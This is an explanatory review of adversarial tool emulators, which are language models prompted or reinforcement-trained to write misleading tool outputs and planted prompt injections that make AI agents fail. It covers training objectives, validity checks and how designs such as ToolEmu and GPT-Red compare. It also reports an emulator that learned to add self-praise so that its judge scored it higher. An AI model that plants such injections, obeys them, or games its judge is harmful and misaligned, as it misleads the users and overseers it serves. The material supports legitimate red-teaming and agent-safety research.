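# Prompted and reinforcement-trained adversarial tool emulators

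## What is an adversarial tool emulator?

A tool emulator is a language model that stands in for an AI agent's tools. When the agent tries to look up a meeting or send an email, the request goes to the emulator instead of a real calendar or mail server, and the emulator writes the text that the tool would have returned. An adversarial tool emulator writes text intended to make the agent fail. Developers count the failures to learn how far they can trust an agent before giving it access to real accounts. They also train on the failures so that the next version of the agent fails less often.

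Developers can make an emulator adversarial by prompting an already trained language model to set traps for the agent (a prompted emulator), or by training a model further and rewarding it each time the agent fails (a trained emulator).

### How an agent uses tools

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary code. The model writes a call, which names a tool and its arguments. The code runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes another call or a final answer. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. At step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from the user's instruction $u$ and the history of earlier actions and results. The environment $E$ returns an observation $\omega_t = E(a_t)$, and the loop adds both to the history. The loop ends when the agent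 finishes the task or reaches a step limit.

A user asks an agent for a taxi to Tuesday's budget meeting. The agent calls the calendar tool with the words "budget meeting" and gets back a short record containing "Tuesday, 14:00, head office". It then uses the taxi tool to request a 13:30 pickup and reports the booking.

That record is all the agent sees of the calendar, so it would have booked the same taxi if another program had written the same line of text. This is why emulation works, since a developer can replace $E$ with a language model without changing the agent's side of the loop. For the same reason, one bad line of text can do a lot of damage.

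### Why replace the real tools?

Researchers emulate tools mostly because real ones are difficult to train agents against. Training an agent can take millions of tool calls, which *GTM* (2025) calls economically infeasible when each call costs money. *ParaAgent* (2026) adds that live services are unstable and expose private data. An agent will also sometimes do harm while it learns, such as deleting the wrong folder or paying the wrong person. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists safety alongside cost and privacy, and notes that nobody can rerun the real world from the same starting point.

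Engineers can build a sandboxed copy of each tool by hand, but that is slow. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes in ToolEmu, an early emulator built on the language model GPT-4, and about 8 hours in real sandboxes. In February 2026, *CM2* described simulation by language models as the dominant approach to training tool-using agents with reinforcement learning.

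*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a different reason to use an emulator, and it is the better one for adversarial work. An emulator lets the developer control what a tool returns. The developer can have it return a partial result to see how the agent responds, instead of waiting for a live server to return one by chance.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a model can produce realistic tool feedback without access to the real system, given only the tools' specifications, the interaction history, an example run and the expected response format. But the emulator has no database. A real calendar stores the time of a budget meeting and returns it whenever the agent asks. An emulator has to find the time in its prompt, or invent one and keep using it for the rest of the run. The Qwen Team found that without a detailed description of the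 starting state, the simulation became less accurate and agents gained less from training in it.

### A hostile calendar

Suppose the organiser moved the budget meeting from 10:00 to 14:00 last week, and an email in the user's inbox announces the change. A faithful emulator would return 14:00, but an adversarial one returns 10:00, in the right format and with the right room. The agent then orders the taxi for 9:30, and the user arrives about four hours early.

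A standard emulator receives the task and the tools. An adversarial emulator works the same way and differs only in also receiving a description of what could go wrong. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o writes each observation as $\omega_t = M_s(d_u, \tau_{t-1}, a_t)$, where $M_s$ is the emulator, $\tau_{t-1}$ is the history, and $d_u$ contains the user's instruction, the available tools, and the harm that the run should bring about.

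The outdated time is a fair test because the email exists, and an agent that checked the inbox could still book the taxi for the right time. If the emulator had also removed the email, no agent could have succeeded, so failing would not be evidence of a weakness in this one. Developers therefore add a validity check, which rejects outputs that no real tool or third party could produce, or that make the task impossible. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary trained at OpenAI that earns a reward of zero for invalid attacks, which are identified by a mix of ordinary code and language-model judges. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary against web agents and states that it did not verify whether a task remained feasible after an attack, so some of the failures it counts may have been unavoidable.

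### Tool faults and prompt injections

The outdated meeting time is a tool fault because the output is wrong but contains no instruction. In a prompt injection, the calendar returns the correct 14:00, but the event's description also contains an instruction for the agent to do something the user never asked for. Whoever sent the invitation could have written that description. Calendar descriptions are among the places where Wallace and colleagues let their adversary write.

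The two call for different defences. An agent that never obeyed instructions found in tool results would be safe from the injection. The same habit would do nothing about the outdated time, because there the agent is already doing exactly what the user wanted, with the wrong number. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, draw the line in the same place when they sort attacks on agents: "misinformation" covers false, outdated or unreliable claims, and "indirect prompt injection" covers instructions that arrive through outside content. (Their misinformation is deliberate, while most stale calendar entries are accidents. The agent reads the same text either way.)

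Faults also differ in how easily an agent can notice them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults an agent can read from those it must infer. A timeout produces an error message, while a corrupted value or the outdated meeting time arrives with the right type and no warning. These quiet faults seem more dangerous. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, injected twelve types of fault into the tool responses of five agents. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they had usually used an incorrect output confidently rather than crashed.

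Ordinary faults are common, too. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports that 24,510 of 177,700 tool returns, about 14%, were errors in a log of agents working through nine public benchmarks. An emulator that always gives a clean answer is therefore less realistic than it looks. Simulating ordinary faults such as timeouts doesn't require a language model, though. *ParaAgent* uses plain rules to inject rate limits and network failures, and uses a trained model only for responses to valid requests. A language model is worth using as an adversary when the bad output has to look right, as with quiet faults and injections. Research on trained adversaries has focused heavily on injections.

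### Training for fidelity and training for failure

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The policy is the rule being trained, which assigns probabilities to the possible next outputs given everything so far. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights. A frozen model's weights don't change during the training run, so it doesn't learn, though it still responds differently to different inputs.

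An agent's policy chooses tool calls, and the tools are part of its environment. Developers train an emulator with these roles reversed, so the emulator's policy chooses tool outputs and the agent is part of the environment that responds to them.

Rewards alone tend to pull a model a long way from where it started, so many training runs include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they match. Leaving out the details of particular algorithms, the training run then maximises

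$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy (usually the starting model), and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. With $\beta$ at zero, an adversary is free to turn into anything that scores well, including something that no longer writes like a calendar. With $\beta$ very large it hardly changes at all. Wang and colleagues include such a term for both their adversary and their agent.

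An emulator's behavior depends on the reward used to train it, and the literature describes very different rewards in similar words. In its RL stage, *Qwen-AgentWorld* trains the emulator for fidelity. The emulator predicts what a real environment returned in a recorded interaction, and a judge model scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average is multiplied by five to give a reward between 5 and 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the output and awards either 0 or 25, and the training run weights the judge and the program nine to one. One reason for the program is that the emulator had started adding self-praise to its outputs, such as remarks that the operation had gone perfectly, because the judge scored those outputs higher.

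All of this works without an agent acting on the prediction. But a failure reward depends on what the agent does next, so the developer must run the agent on the emulator's output, often several times, and see whether the task goes wrong.

The calendar example shows how much the two rewards differ. If the recorded time is 14:00, an emulator that returns 10:00 loses points for factuality under fidelity training, whatever the agent does with the answer. Under failure training, the same 10:00 earns a full reward if the agent books the early taxi and nothing if the agent checks the inbox first. The correct 14:00, the best answer under fidelity training, earns almost nothing under failure training. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards its environment model for a third aim, writing whole tasks whose difficulty matches the agent's current ability, so a task that the agent always fails scores poorly.

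A faithful emulator can still be made adversarial by prompting it. The Qwen Team instructed its finished emulator to inject intermittent errors, withhold intermediate results or let part of a batch fail, and then trained agents against it. On MCPMark, a test of 127 multi-step tool tasks, the agent's average score rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. Training against the same emulator without those instructions raised it only to 24.6%. Although the emulator was itself trained, it counts as prompted here because its weights stay fixed while the agent runs and it was never rewarded for an agent's failure.

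### Four designs

The main designs differ in who writes the hostile output and in which models learn.

| Design | Who writes the hostile output | How much the adversary controls | Which models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | A prompted GPT-4 | The output of every tool | None |
| GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | The trained adversary | One tool response, or a few unprivileged files | The adversary and a population of agents |
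| AdvSim2Real (Hashmi and colleagues) | A frozen web simulator, at the request of a trained adversary | One injection per run | The adversary and the agent, in turns, after a stage that trains a task-writing model and the agent |
| AgentSafeEvo (Wang and colleagues) | The trained adversary | The user's request, the tool definitions and the tool replies | The adversary and the agent |

ToolEmu is the simplest form of the emulator. GPT-4 simulates 36 toolkits containing 311 tools and makes up every observation the agent receives.

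GPT-Red controls much less. The training procedure starts from an existing agent task, such as reading email, and interrupts it at a chosen tool call. The adversary typically sees the user's latest message and the original tool response, and it rewrites the part of the response that an outsider could plausibly have written. The agent then continues the task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives examples of what the adversary might control, including an email body, a banner on a web page and part of a local file. The environment supplies everything else, so the adversary doesn't have to keep an imaginary world consistent.

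AdvSim2Real splits the writing between two models. The adversary chooses what instruction to plant and at which step, and passes this request to a simulator, which predicts the next web page from the agent's last action and includes the planted notice. Because the simulator was trained on real web pages, it tends to tone down or drop requests that no page author could carry out, so it serves as a rough validity check that nobody had to program. But Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that it can also leave out requested content or remove a button that the task needs. They keep both the simulator and the judge of success frozen so that every version of the agent is measured the same way, though they note that this does not make the simulator's predictions correct.

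The adversary in AgentSafeEvo has the most freedom. It receives a scenario, an intention and a set of tools, and composes the whole task before the agent starts, including sample tool calls and their replies. The harmful element can be in the user's request, a tool's description or a reply, or it can arise from a combination of harmless-looking parts. This is also the only one of the three trained adversaries whose stated attacks include fault-like content, since misinformation is one of its six attack types.

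Most of the evidence about training comes from these last three designs and related ones such as ARLAS. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARLAS as training an adversary to hide harmful instructions in the tool outputs that an agent reads. None of these designs is quite a fully trained emulator, which would be a single model that answers every call as it comes, keeps its answers consistent over a long run, and learns from the agent's failures. GPT-Red edits one response, AdvSim2Real's adversary leaves the writing to another model, and AgentSafeEvo's adversary writes its replies in advance.

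They are still closely related, and findings about what a failure reward does to a language model probably carry over well. Findings about validity carry over less reliably, because an adversary that controls only one email body has few ways to cheat, while an emulator that writes the agent's entire environment can make any task fail by making it impossible.

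## How does a prompted emulator make an agent fail, and where does it fall short?

Making a prompted emulator adversarial requires only a few extra sentences of instruction and some information about the task that the agent doesn't have.

### ToolEmu

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). ToolEmu is now dated, since it used GPT-4 as both emulator and judge and tested agents that are several generations old, but later prompted emulators still follow much the same steps.

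A run starts with a request from a well-meaning user who leaves out something important, such as which files are safe to delete. Each time the agent calls a tool, the emulator reads the tool's specification and the run so far, then writes a result in the format the specification requires.

The standard emulator is meant to return what the real tool would. The adversarial version also receives a description of what the user left unsaid and the harm that could follow, with instructions to write results that make the harm more likely. Since there is no real file system, it can make up a folder's contents during the run, such as the only copy of someone's thesis.

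After the run, GPT-4 reads the whole transcript under a second prompt and rates how risky the agent's actions were. It also rates helpfulness under a third prompt, because an agent could otherwise look perfectly safe by refusing every request. The full set has 144 test cases. *Breaking Agents* (2024) describes batch experiments on an emulator of the same size, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the tool outputs.

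Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases, according to the automatic judge. Ruan and colleagues had human reviewers check the findings, and they concluded that 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu would be genuine failures with real tools. Nearly a third would not, either because the emulator had written something unrealistic or because the judge had labeled safe behavior as dangerous. That rate is good for a list of problems that a developer will check by hand, but poor for a training reward, because nobody checks those.

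### Two simulators and one hint

Zhou and colleagues wrote nearly identical prompts for two GPT-4o simulators, one standard and one adversarial, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Under both prompts, the simulator must return realistic results without placeholders, may return an error message only where the tool's description provides for one, and may not refuse a call. The adversarial prompt adds the potential harm for the task and an instruction to lead the agent into it.

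Each prompt also contains worked examples. In one pair, a user wants to give a dog walker, Jane Smith, recurring access to the house. In the standard example, the request includes her email address and the search returns one guest of that name. In the adversarial example, the request leaves out her email address and the search returns two Jane Smiths. The second result contains no false information or instructions, and a real guest list could easily look like that. But the agent can't tell which Jane Smith is the dog walker, so it has to ask the user. An agent that picks the first may let the wrong person into the house.

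In another example, the user asks the agent to post a text file on Twitter. The standard simulator fills the file with a cheerful sentence, while the adversarial one fills it with the user's income and an insult about a colleague. The agent fails if it posts the text without comment.

To collect such failures, Zhou and colleagues pair a set of tools with one of ten kinds of harm, such as data loss or financial loss, and have GPT-4o write user requests that could lead to that harm. The agent works on each request for up to 15 steps. A judge model checks each action, and the simulator writes a result only if the action is safe. The run stops at the first unsafe action, and the procedure saves everything that led up to it. The saved histories average 2.63 steps, so agents that fail tend to do so early.

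The judge is another copy of GPT-4o, which also receives the description of the harm. It rates an action by what the action would do in reality, so a command to wipe the disk counts as unsafe even if the simulator rejects it for lack of permissions. GPT-4o can recognise mistakes that it makes itself. In one example, it acted as the agent and set a baby's room to 0°C because the user asked for it, but recognised the danger once its prompt told it to look for one. Zhou and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with people by using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On safety, kappa was 0.625 among three human annotators and 0.512 between them and the judge.

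On 50 scenarios built from ToolEmu's tasks, the best commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted safely in 38% of cases. GPT-4 acted safely in 28.6%, and in only 8.2% when it had to do so five times in a row. These scores are low partly because the procedure saves only histories that have already led an agent into an unsafe action. They are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

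It is also unclear how much the hint contributes. Zhou and colleagues expected it to help find threats faster, but they don't report how many failures each simulator produced. Much of the danger was present before the emulator generated any output. About two thirds of the scenarios built from ToolEmu's tasks involve an underspecified request, and only 18% contain malicious content in the tool results.

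The traps seem to resemble real ones. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on safe responses to the saved histories, then tested them on 32 risky cases that annotators had collected by running terminal commands on real systems. The rate of safe responses rose for all four models, by about 29 percentage points on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 31.3% to 62.5%.

### Adapting with fixed weights

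An emulator with fixed weights can still change its behaviour during a training run if something watches the agent and edits what the emulator reads. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, steer a whole simulated environment with a single number. Their system, TRUSTEE, uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write the tasks, play the user, play the tools and score each run as −1, 0 or 1. Only the agent learns. After training step $n$, the system compares the average reward $\bar r_n$ with two thresholds and adjusts a difficulty level $D$:

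$$D_{n+1} = \begin{cases} D_n + \delta & \text{if } \bar r_n > \eta_{\text{high}} \\ D_n - \delta & \text{if } \bar r_n < \eta_{\text{low}} \\ D_n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As $D$ rises, the agent has more tools to choose from and longer tasks to finish, its own instructions become vaguer, the user knows less and asks less clearly, and the judge applies more criteria.

With a second copy of Qwen3-8B as the agent, training raised its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, from 39.88 to 46.38. When Tang and colleagues fixed the difficulty at its maximum from the start, the agent reached only 41.50. When they fixed only the number of tools at its maximum, the score fell to 27.38, well below the untrained model's. An environment that is too hard too early can evidently leave an agent worse than it was before training, which is a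 risk for anyone building an adversarial emulator for training.

TRUSTEE doesn't search for failures, and it lowers the difficulty when the agent fails too often. The difficulty level affects the task, the agent's instructions and the judge's criteria, but it doesn't directly affect the tool emulator, whose prompt contains only the tool descriptions, the user's goal and the transcript. A developer could also use the difficulty level to control the tool outputs, so that more of them go wrong as the agent improves.

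A more flexible controller can read the training logs and decide what to change. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, as this controller. At fixed intervals, it reads the transcripts, tool records, rewards and training statistics, determines whether the agent or its surroundings caused a problem, and edits the simulated user, the rewards or the training settings while the run continues. It keeps a folder of notes on what it learns and consults them before making later changes, including in later runs.

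The gains are large on ColBench, where an agent must question a simulated collaborator to write the right program. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way met the stricter success criterion on 60.0% of tasks, against 43.9% for the strongest earlier method and 20.0% for ordinary training with the same algorithm. A cruder meta-agent reached only 20.7%. It lacked both the rule-based user that EAU mixes with a language-model user and the instructions for making changes during a run. The gain was much smaller on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, from 18.5 with ordinary training to 21.5.

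EAU mainly adapts the user and the rewards, and its tools are ordinary code. One setting for its travel tasks appears, from its name, to control how often a search fails, but Cai and colleagues list it only as available. EAU's log is still useful to anyone who wants to adapt an adversary the same way. In two ColBench runs, the meta-agent changed a setting 15 times. When it let the simulated user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the user gave away the reference solution. It also had the user volunteer information more often, which raised one measure of success but led the agent to ask fewer questions, defeating the purpose of the exercise. It undid both changes. Trying three values of another setting made no difference larger than the noise in the score, which was 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. The meta-agent also withdrew three of its own explanations of score changes. An adversary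 that revises its traps after reading the logs would face the same noise and could easily keep a useless trap because of one lucky run.

### A calendar without a database

An emulator has no database, so it can easily contradict its earlier outputs. Even the people who write the prompts make this mistake. In one of the worked examples that Zhou and colleagues give their standard simulator, a search returns a guest with one ID, the agent grants access to a different ID, and the tool reports success. A real guest system would probably have returned an error.

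The problem should get worse as runs get longer. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit on the number of turns, their agent's score fell from 46.38 to 44.25, and they suspect that the 8B emulator's feedback became unreliable. Most of their tools were also stateless, meaning that a call looks something up without changing anything. They leave open whether a language model can reliably simulate tools that book flights or write files.

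When the transcript has no answer, the emulator makes one up. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, which presents a system called Simia, includes an example in which an agent requests a customer's details. The simulator writes in its reasoning that the example run in its prompt doesn't contain them, then invents an email address, a street address, a date of birth and a payment card. This is harmless if the agent only needs some customer to practise on. But when an agent has been given an outdated meeting time and checks the inbox, the emulator may invent an inbox without the email that announced the change, accidentally making the task impossible.

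Inconsistent emulator responses cause a further problem in training, where the agent attempts the same task many times. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) traces this problem to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, scores each attempt at a task against the average of a group of attempts. If the calendar returns 14:00 in one attempt and 10:00 in another after exactly the same call, the second attempt may score lower only because of that difference, and training then discourages whatever the agent did in that attempt.

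*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* addresses this by storing past calls and results, and the simulator looks up similar calls before it answers. *CM2* replays a recorded tool result when it has one and uses the language model only when it doesn't. *CM2* also reports that giving rewards at more points along a run amplified the noise from simulated tools and model judges, so it uses fewer rewards with more detailed criteria. For an adversarial emulator, the store of past results would have to hold both the false meeting time and the true one, and record which is which.

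### Critics and a counterexample

Some researchers prefer not to simulate tools with a language model. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe simulated environments as prone to hallucinations and inconsistencies, and rate them as not consistent, stable over time, or transparent. They instead have language models write each environment as a program with stored data, and have built 191 this way. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated tools hinder reproducible evaluation and reliable training because they can respond differently each time, and cite ToolEmu as an example.

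Mou and colleagues keep a prompted adversary but put it inside a programmed world. The adversary looks for a text field that one tool can write and another will later read, such as a comment or the body of an email, and adds its instruction there. The instruction becomes part of the stored data, so it is still there on every later read. At the end, a program checks the data to see whether the attack worked. This design suits prompt injections, because the program stores the state and the model only has to write the deceptive text. It is less useful for tool faults, because the adversary writes only in free text and skips fields such as IDs and timestamps. It could add an instruction to the budget meeting's description but couldn't change the meeting's time.

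Programmed environments have errors too. Song and colleagues test each one with 100 calls and keep it if a checking model approves at least 85% of the results. They also say that simulated environments are unreliable, but they don't measure this. *EnvSimBench* (2026) provides a way to measure it, using 400 cases from 167 programmed environments in which a language model has to predict what the program would do. Tang and colleagues compared how agents performed after training in simulated and programmed environments. On the multi-turn test, an 8B agent scored 46.38 after training in their simulated environment and 44.50 after training in EnvScaler's programmed ones. A 4B agent did worse with the simulated environment, scoring 35.62 compared with 38.75 for the programmed ones.

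The best evidence for simulation predates both criticisms. In November 2025, Simia's developers used reinforcement learning to train one agent with the reasoning model o4-mini simulating the tools, and another with the real tools of OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. They then tested both on the real benchmark. The agent trained on simulated feedback completed 64.7% of tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the agent trained with the real tools. Training a 32B model to imitate simulated transcripts also raised its average score on two parts of τ²-bench from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2.

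Surprisingly, the simulated tools were better for training agents than the originals, and the developers attribute this partly to their error messages. OfficeBench's own tools return short, fixed messages, whereas the simulator explained what had gone wrong, for example that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct itself. The simulator was therefore more useful partly because it was less faithful to the real tools. In an adversarial emulator, this tendency to explain problems is a drawback, because agents most need practice with faults that they have to notice themselves.

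Simia therefore answers the doubt about reliable training, at least for ordinary skills, but not the doubt about evaluation. Occasional simulation errors can partly average out over thousands of training runs, but a search for failures selects for them. Suppose an emulator contradicts itself in 10 of every 100 runs, and the agent fails 8 of those 10 because of the contradiction. If the agent also fails 9 of the 90 sound runs, the emulator caused 8 of the 17 failures. If a better agent still fails those 8 but only 2 of the sound runs, the emulator caused 8 of the 10 failures. These figures are invented, but they show why ToolEmu's 68.8% wouldn't apply to a modern agent. As agents improve, an emulator has to become more consistent to keep its findings equally trustworthy.

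### Traps that don't improve

Better models may well fix much of the inconsistency, but they won't by themselves help the emulator build on earlier runs. ToolEmu and the simulators of Zhou and colleagues start every run from the same prompt, so if two guests with the same name fooled the agent in run 12, a similar trap is no more likely in run 13. Zhou and colleagues save the successful traps, but use them to train the agent. Their system gets its variety from the list of harms, from repeating each request five times, and from a sampling setting that makes the simulator's wording less predictable.

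An adversary that relies on one kind of attack can give a very misleading estimate of how vulnerable an agent is. Mou and colleagues wrapped their injected instructions in six predefined styles and tested each style on the same tasks. With GPT-5 as the agent, the least effective style worked in 1.18% of attempts and the most effective in 59.14%. A prompted emulator that mostly used the least effective style would have made GPT-5 look almost immune.

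Repetition also hurts training. Tang and colleagues noticed that their difficulty level tended to produce batches of similar tasks, so they chose some of the settings at random for about half the tasks. Without this randomness, the 8B agent's multi-turn score fell from 46.38 to 44.50. Cai and colleagues argue more generally that runs with a fixed simulator become less informative as the agent improves, because the agent has already learned to handle the simulator's usual behavior.

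A developer can add successful traps to the emulator's prompt, and EAU's folder of notes shows that a model can use such a record. But the prompt can hold only a limited number of examples, and the model still has to infer from them why a trap succeeded. EAU's meta-agent got several of those explanations wrong, even though it is a much stronger model than the agents it was training.

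## How is an emulator trained to make an agent fail?

Reinforcement learning lets an adversary build on its earlier successes without a list of them in its prompt. When a tool output makes the agent fail, training makes similar outputs more likely, even if nobody knows why the output worked.

### The objective and the loop

Let $x$ be everything the adversary reads before it writes: the user's task, the run so far and the agent's latest tool call. Let $y$ be the tool output it writes, and let $F(x,y)$ be the probability that the agent then fails. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

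$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[F(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average failure rate over the training tasks, and the second is the KL penalty. *PISmith* (2026), a method for training adversaries to write prompt injections, uses a reward of 1 if the target model carries out the planted task and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the first term is the attack success rate.

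The developer estimates $F$ by running the agent. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent works on a task until it calls a tool.
2. The adversary writes several alternative outputs for that one call.
3. The agent continues from each output, ideally several times, since it may react differently each time.
4. A judge (a program or another language model) decides whether each run failed, and a validity check examines the output itself.
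5. The share of failed runs becomes the output's reward.
6. The training algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the adversary's weights.

The calculation needs only the outcomes of the runs, not the agent's weights, so the agent can be a commercial model accessed through an API.

GPT-Red follows much the same loop, but its adversary can test drafts before it submits one. Wallace and colleagues give it a tool that inserts a draft into the agent's run and reports what happened, sometimes with the probabilities the agent assigned to its own words. The adversary can revise and retest the draft a limited number of times. Only the final version earns a reward, and the loop discards the trial runs. Training therefore improves how the adversary searches for attacks as well as how it writes them.

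### Turning rewards into updates

Most of the trained adversaries discussed here use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Suppose the adversary writes $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for the same call, and they earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training makes an output with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely.

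Comparing rewards within a group matters because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent usually fails a task, the adversary would get a high reward for almost anything it wrote. Subtracting the group's mean reward corrects for this. It also means the developer doesn't need to train a second network to predict the expected reward.

The advantages then enter a loss, which the training run minimises:

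$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|},$$

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\big(e^{\delta_{i,t}} - \delta_{i,t} - 1\big),$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad \delta_{i,t} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

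A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Output $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Each token contributes a term $\ell_{i,t}$, and the loss averages these terms within each output and then across the group. The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the adversary as it was when it wrote the outputs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the adversary as the update changes it. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more likely the token has become during this update.

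The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a successful output had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability reduces the loss only until it reaches 0.12. If the output was unsuccessful, lowering the probability reduces the loss only until it reaches 0.08. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the adversary too much.

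Clipping has no effect at the first step after sampling, though, because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are still the same model and the ratio is exactly 1. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train adversaries against chat models in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, and point out that clipping starts to matter on the second pass over the same batch. Hashmi and colleagues leave out both the ratio and the clipping and keep the rest.

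The last term estimates the KL penalty one token at a time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses groups of 16, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.005$. With this $\beta$, the penalty is weak. A token whose probability has doubled since the start of training incurs a penalty of about 0.001, while advantages are often around 1. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, eight times as large.

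### Four calendar outputs

In the earlier calendar example, the budget meeting is at 14:00 and an email in the inbox confirms it. The adversary writes four outputs for the agent's calendar call. The agent continues four times from each, for sixteen runs in all. The failure rates here are invented, but GRPO would do the same arithmetic with them.

| Calendar output | Failure rate | Advantage with raw failure as the reward | Advantage with a validity check |
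|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00, the correct time | 0 | −1.26 | −0.82 |
| 10:00, with a note that the time changed recently | 0.25 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 10:00, with no note | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| A message that the whole account, inbox included, is locked until Wednesday | 1 | 1.26 | −0.82 |

The fourth output makes the task impossible. An emulator has to stay consistent with its earlier outputs, so every later call to the inbox also fails, and no agent could find out the time.

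With raw failure as the reward, the group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.395. The locked account gets the highest advantage, so training most strongly reinforces the one output that gives no evidence about the agent's judgement. In the next round the adversary locks accounts more often, and those outputs score well again.

A validity check changes the fourth reward from 1 to 0. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.306. The locked account now scores as low as the correct time, and training reinforces the plain 10:00 more than twice as strongly as before.

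Dividing by the standard deviation can give too much weight to small differences in reward. A group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 produces the same advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a single failed run out of sixteen, perhaps a fluke, counts as much as a trap that works every time. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), in which one model writes questions and then answers them, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, for roughly this reason.

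### What a validity check can catch

Some checks are easy to program. Wallace and colleagues sometimes require an attack to match the format of the tool's response, or limit its length. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their adversaries often answered a harmful request themselves instead of persuading the other model to answer it. Their code sets the reward for the adversary's own text to zero when it finds signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

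Checking that the task is still possible is harder. When GPT-Red's adversary replaces an image in a search result, the new image has to preserve the facts and figures that the agent needs. Verifying this takes some understanding of the task, and a language model doing the check will make mistakes.

Invalid attacks are common even when no training encourages them. Mou and colleagues applied six predefined attacks to 300 combinations of environment and task, which gave 1,800 candidates. They removed the invalid ones and those that an agent would never encounter while doing the ordinary task, which left 1,040.

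*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most work to a trained adversarial emulator. Its adversary sits between one agent in a team and that agent's tools. It sees each call and the real result, looks up similar cases in a memory of earlier successes, and decides whether to alter the result. It may alter at most three results per run. The reward is 1 if the team fails its task, with a deduction for badly formatted output or for exceeding the limit.

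That reward does not depend on whether the team could still have succeeded. An adversary that removes a crucial fact from its only source would receive the full reward. This is reasonable for studying the damage a compromised tool could do, since a real intruder wouldn't care whether the task was still possible. It is less useful for finding out where an agent's judgement is poor.

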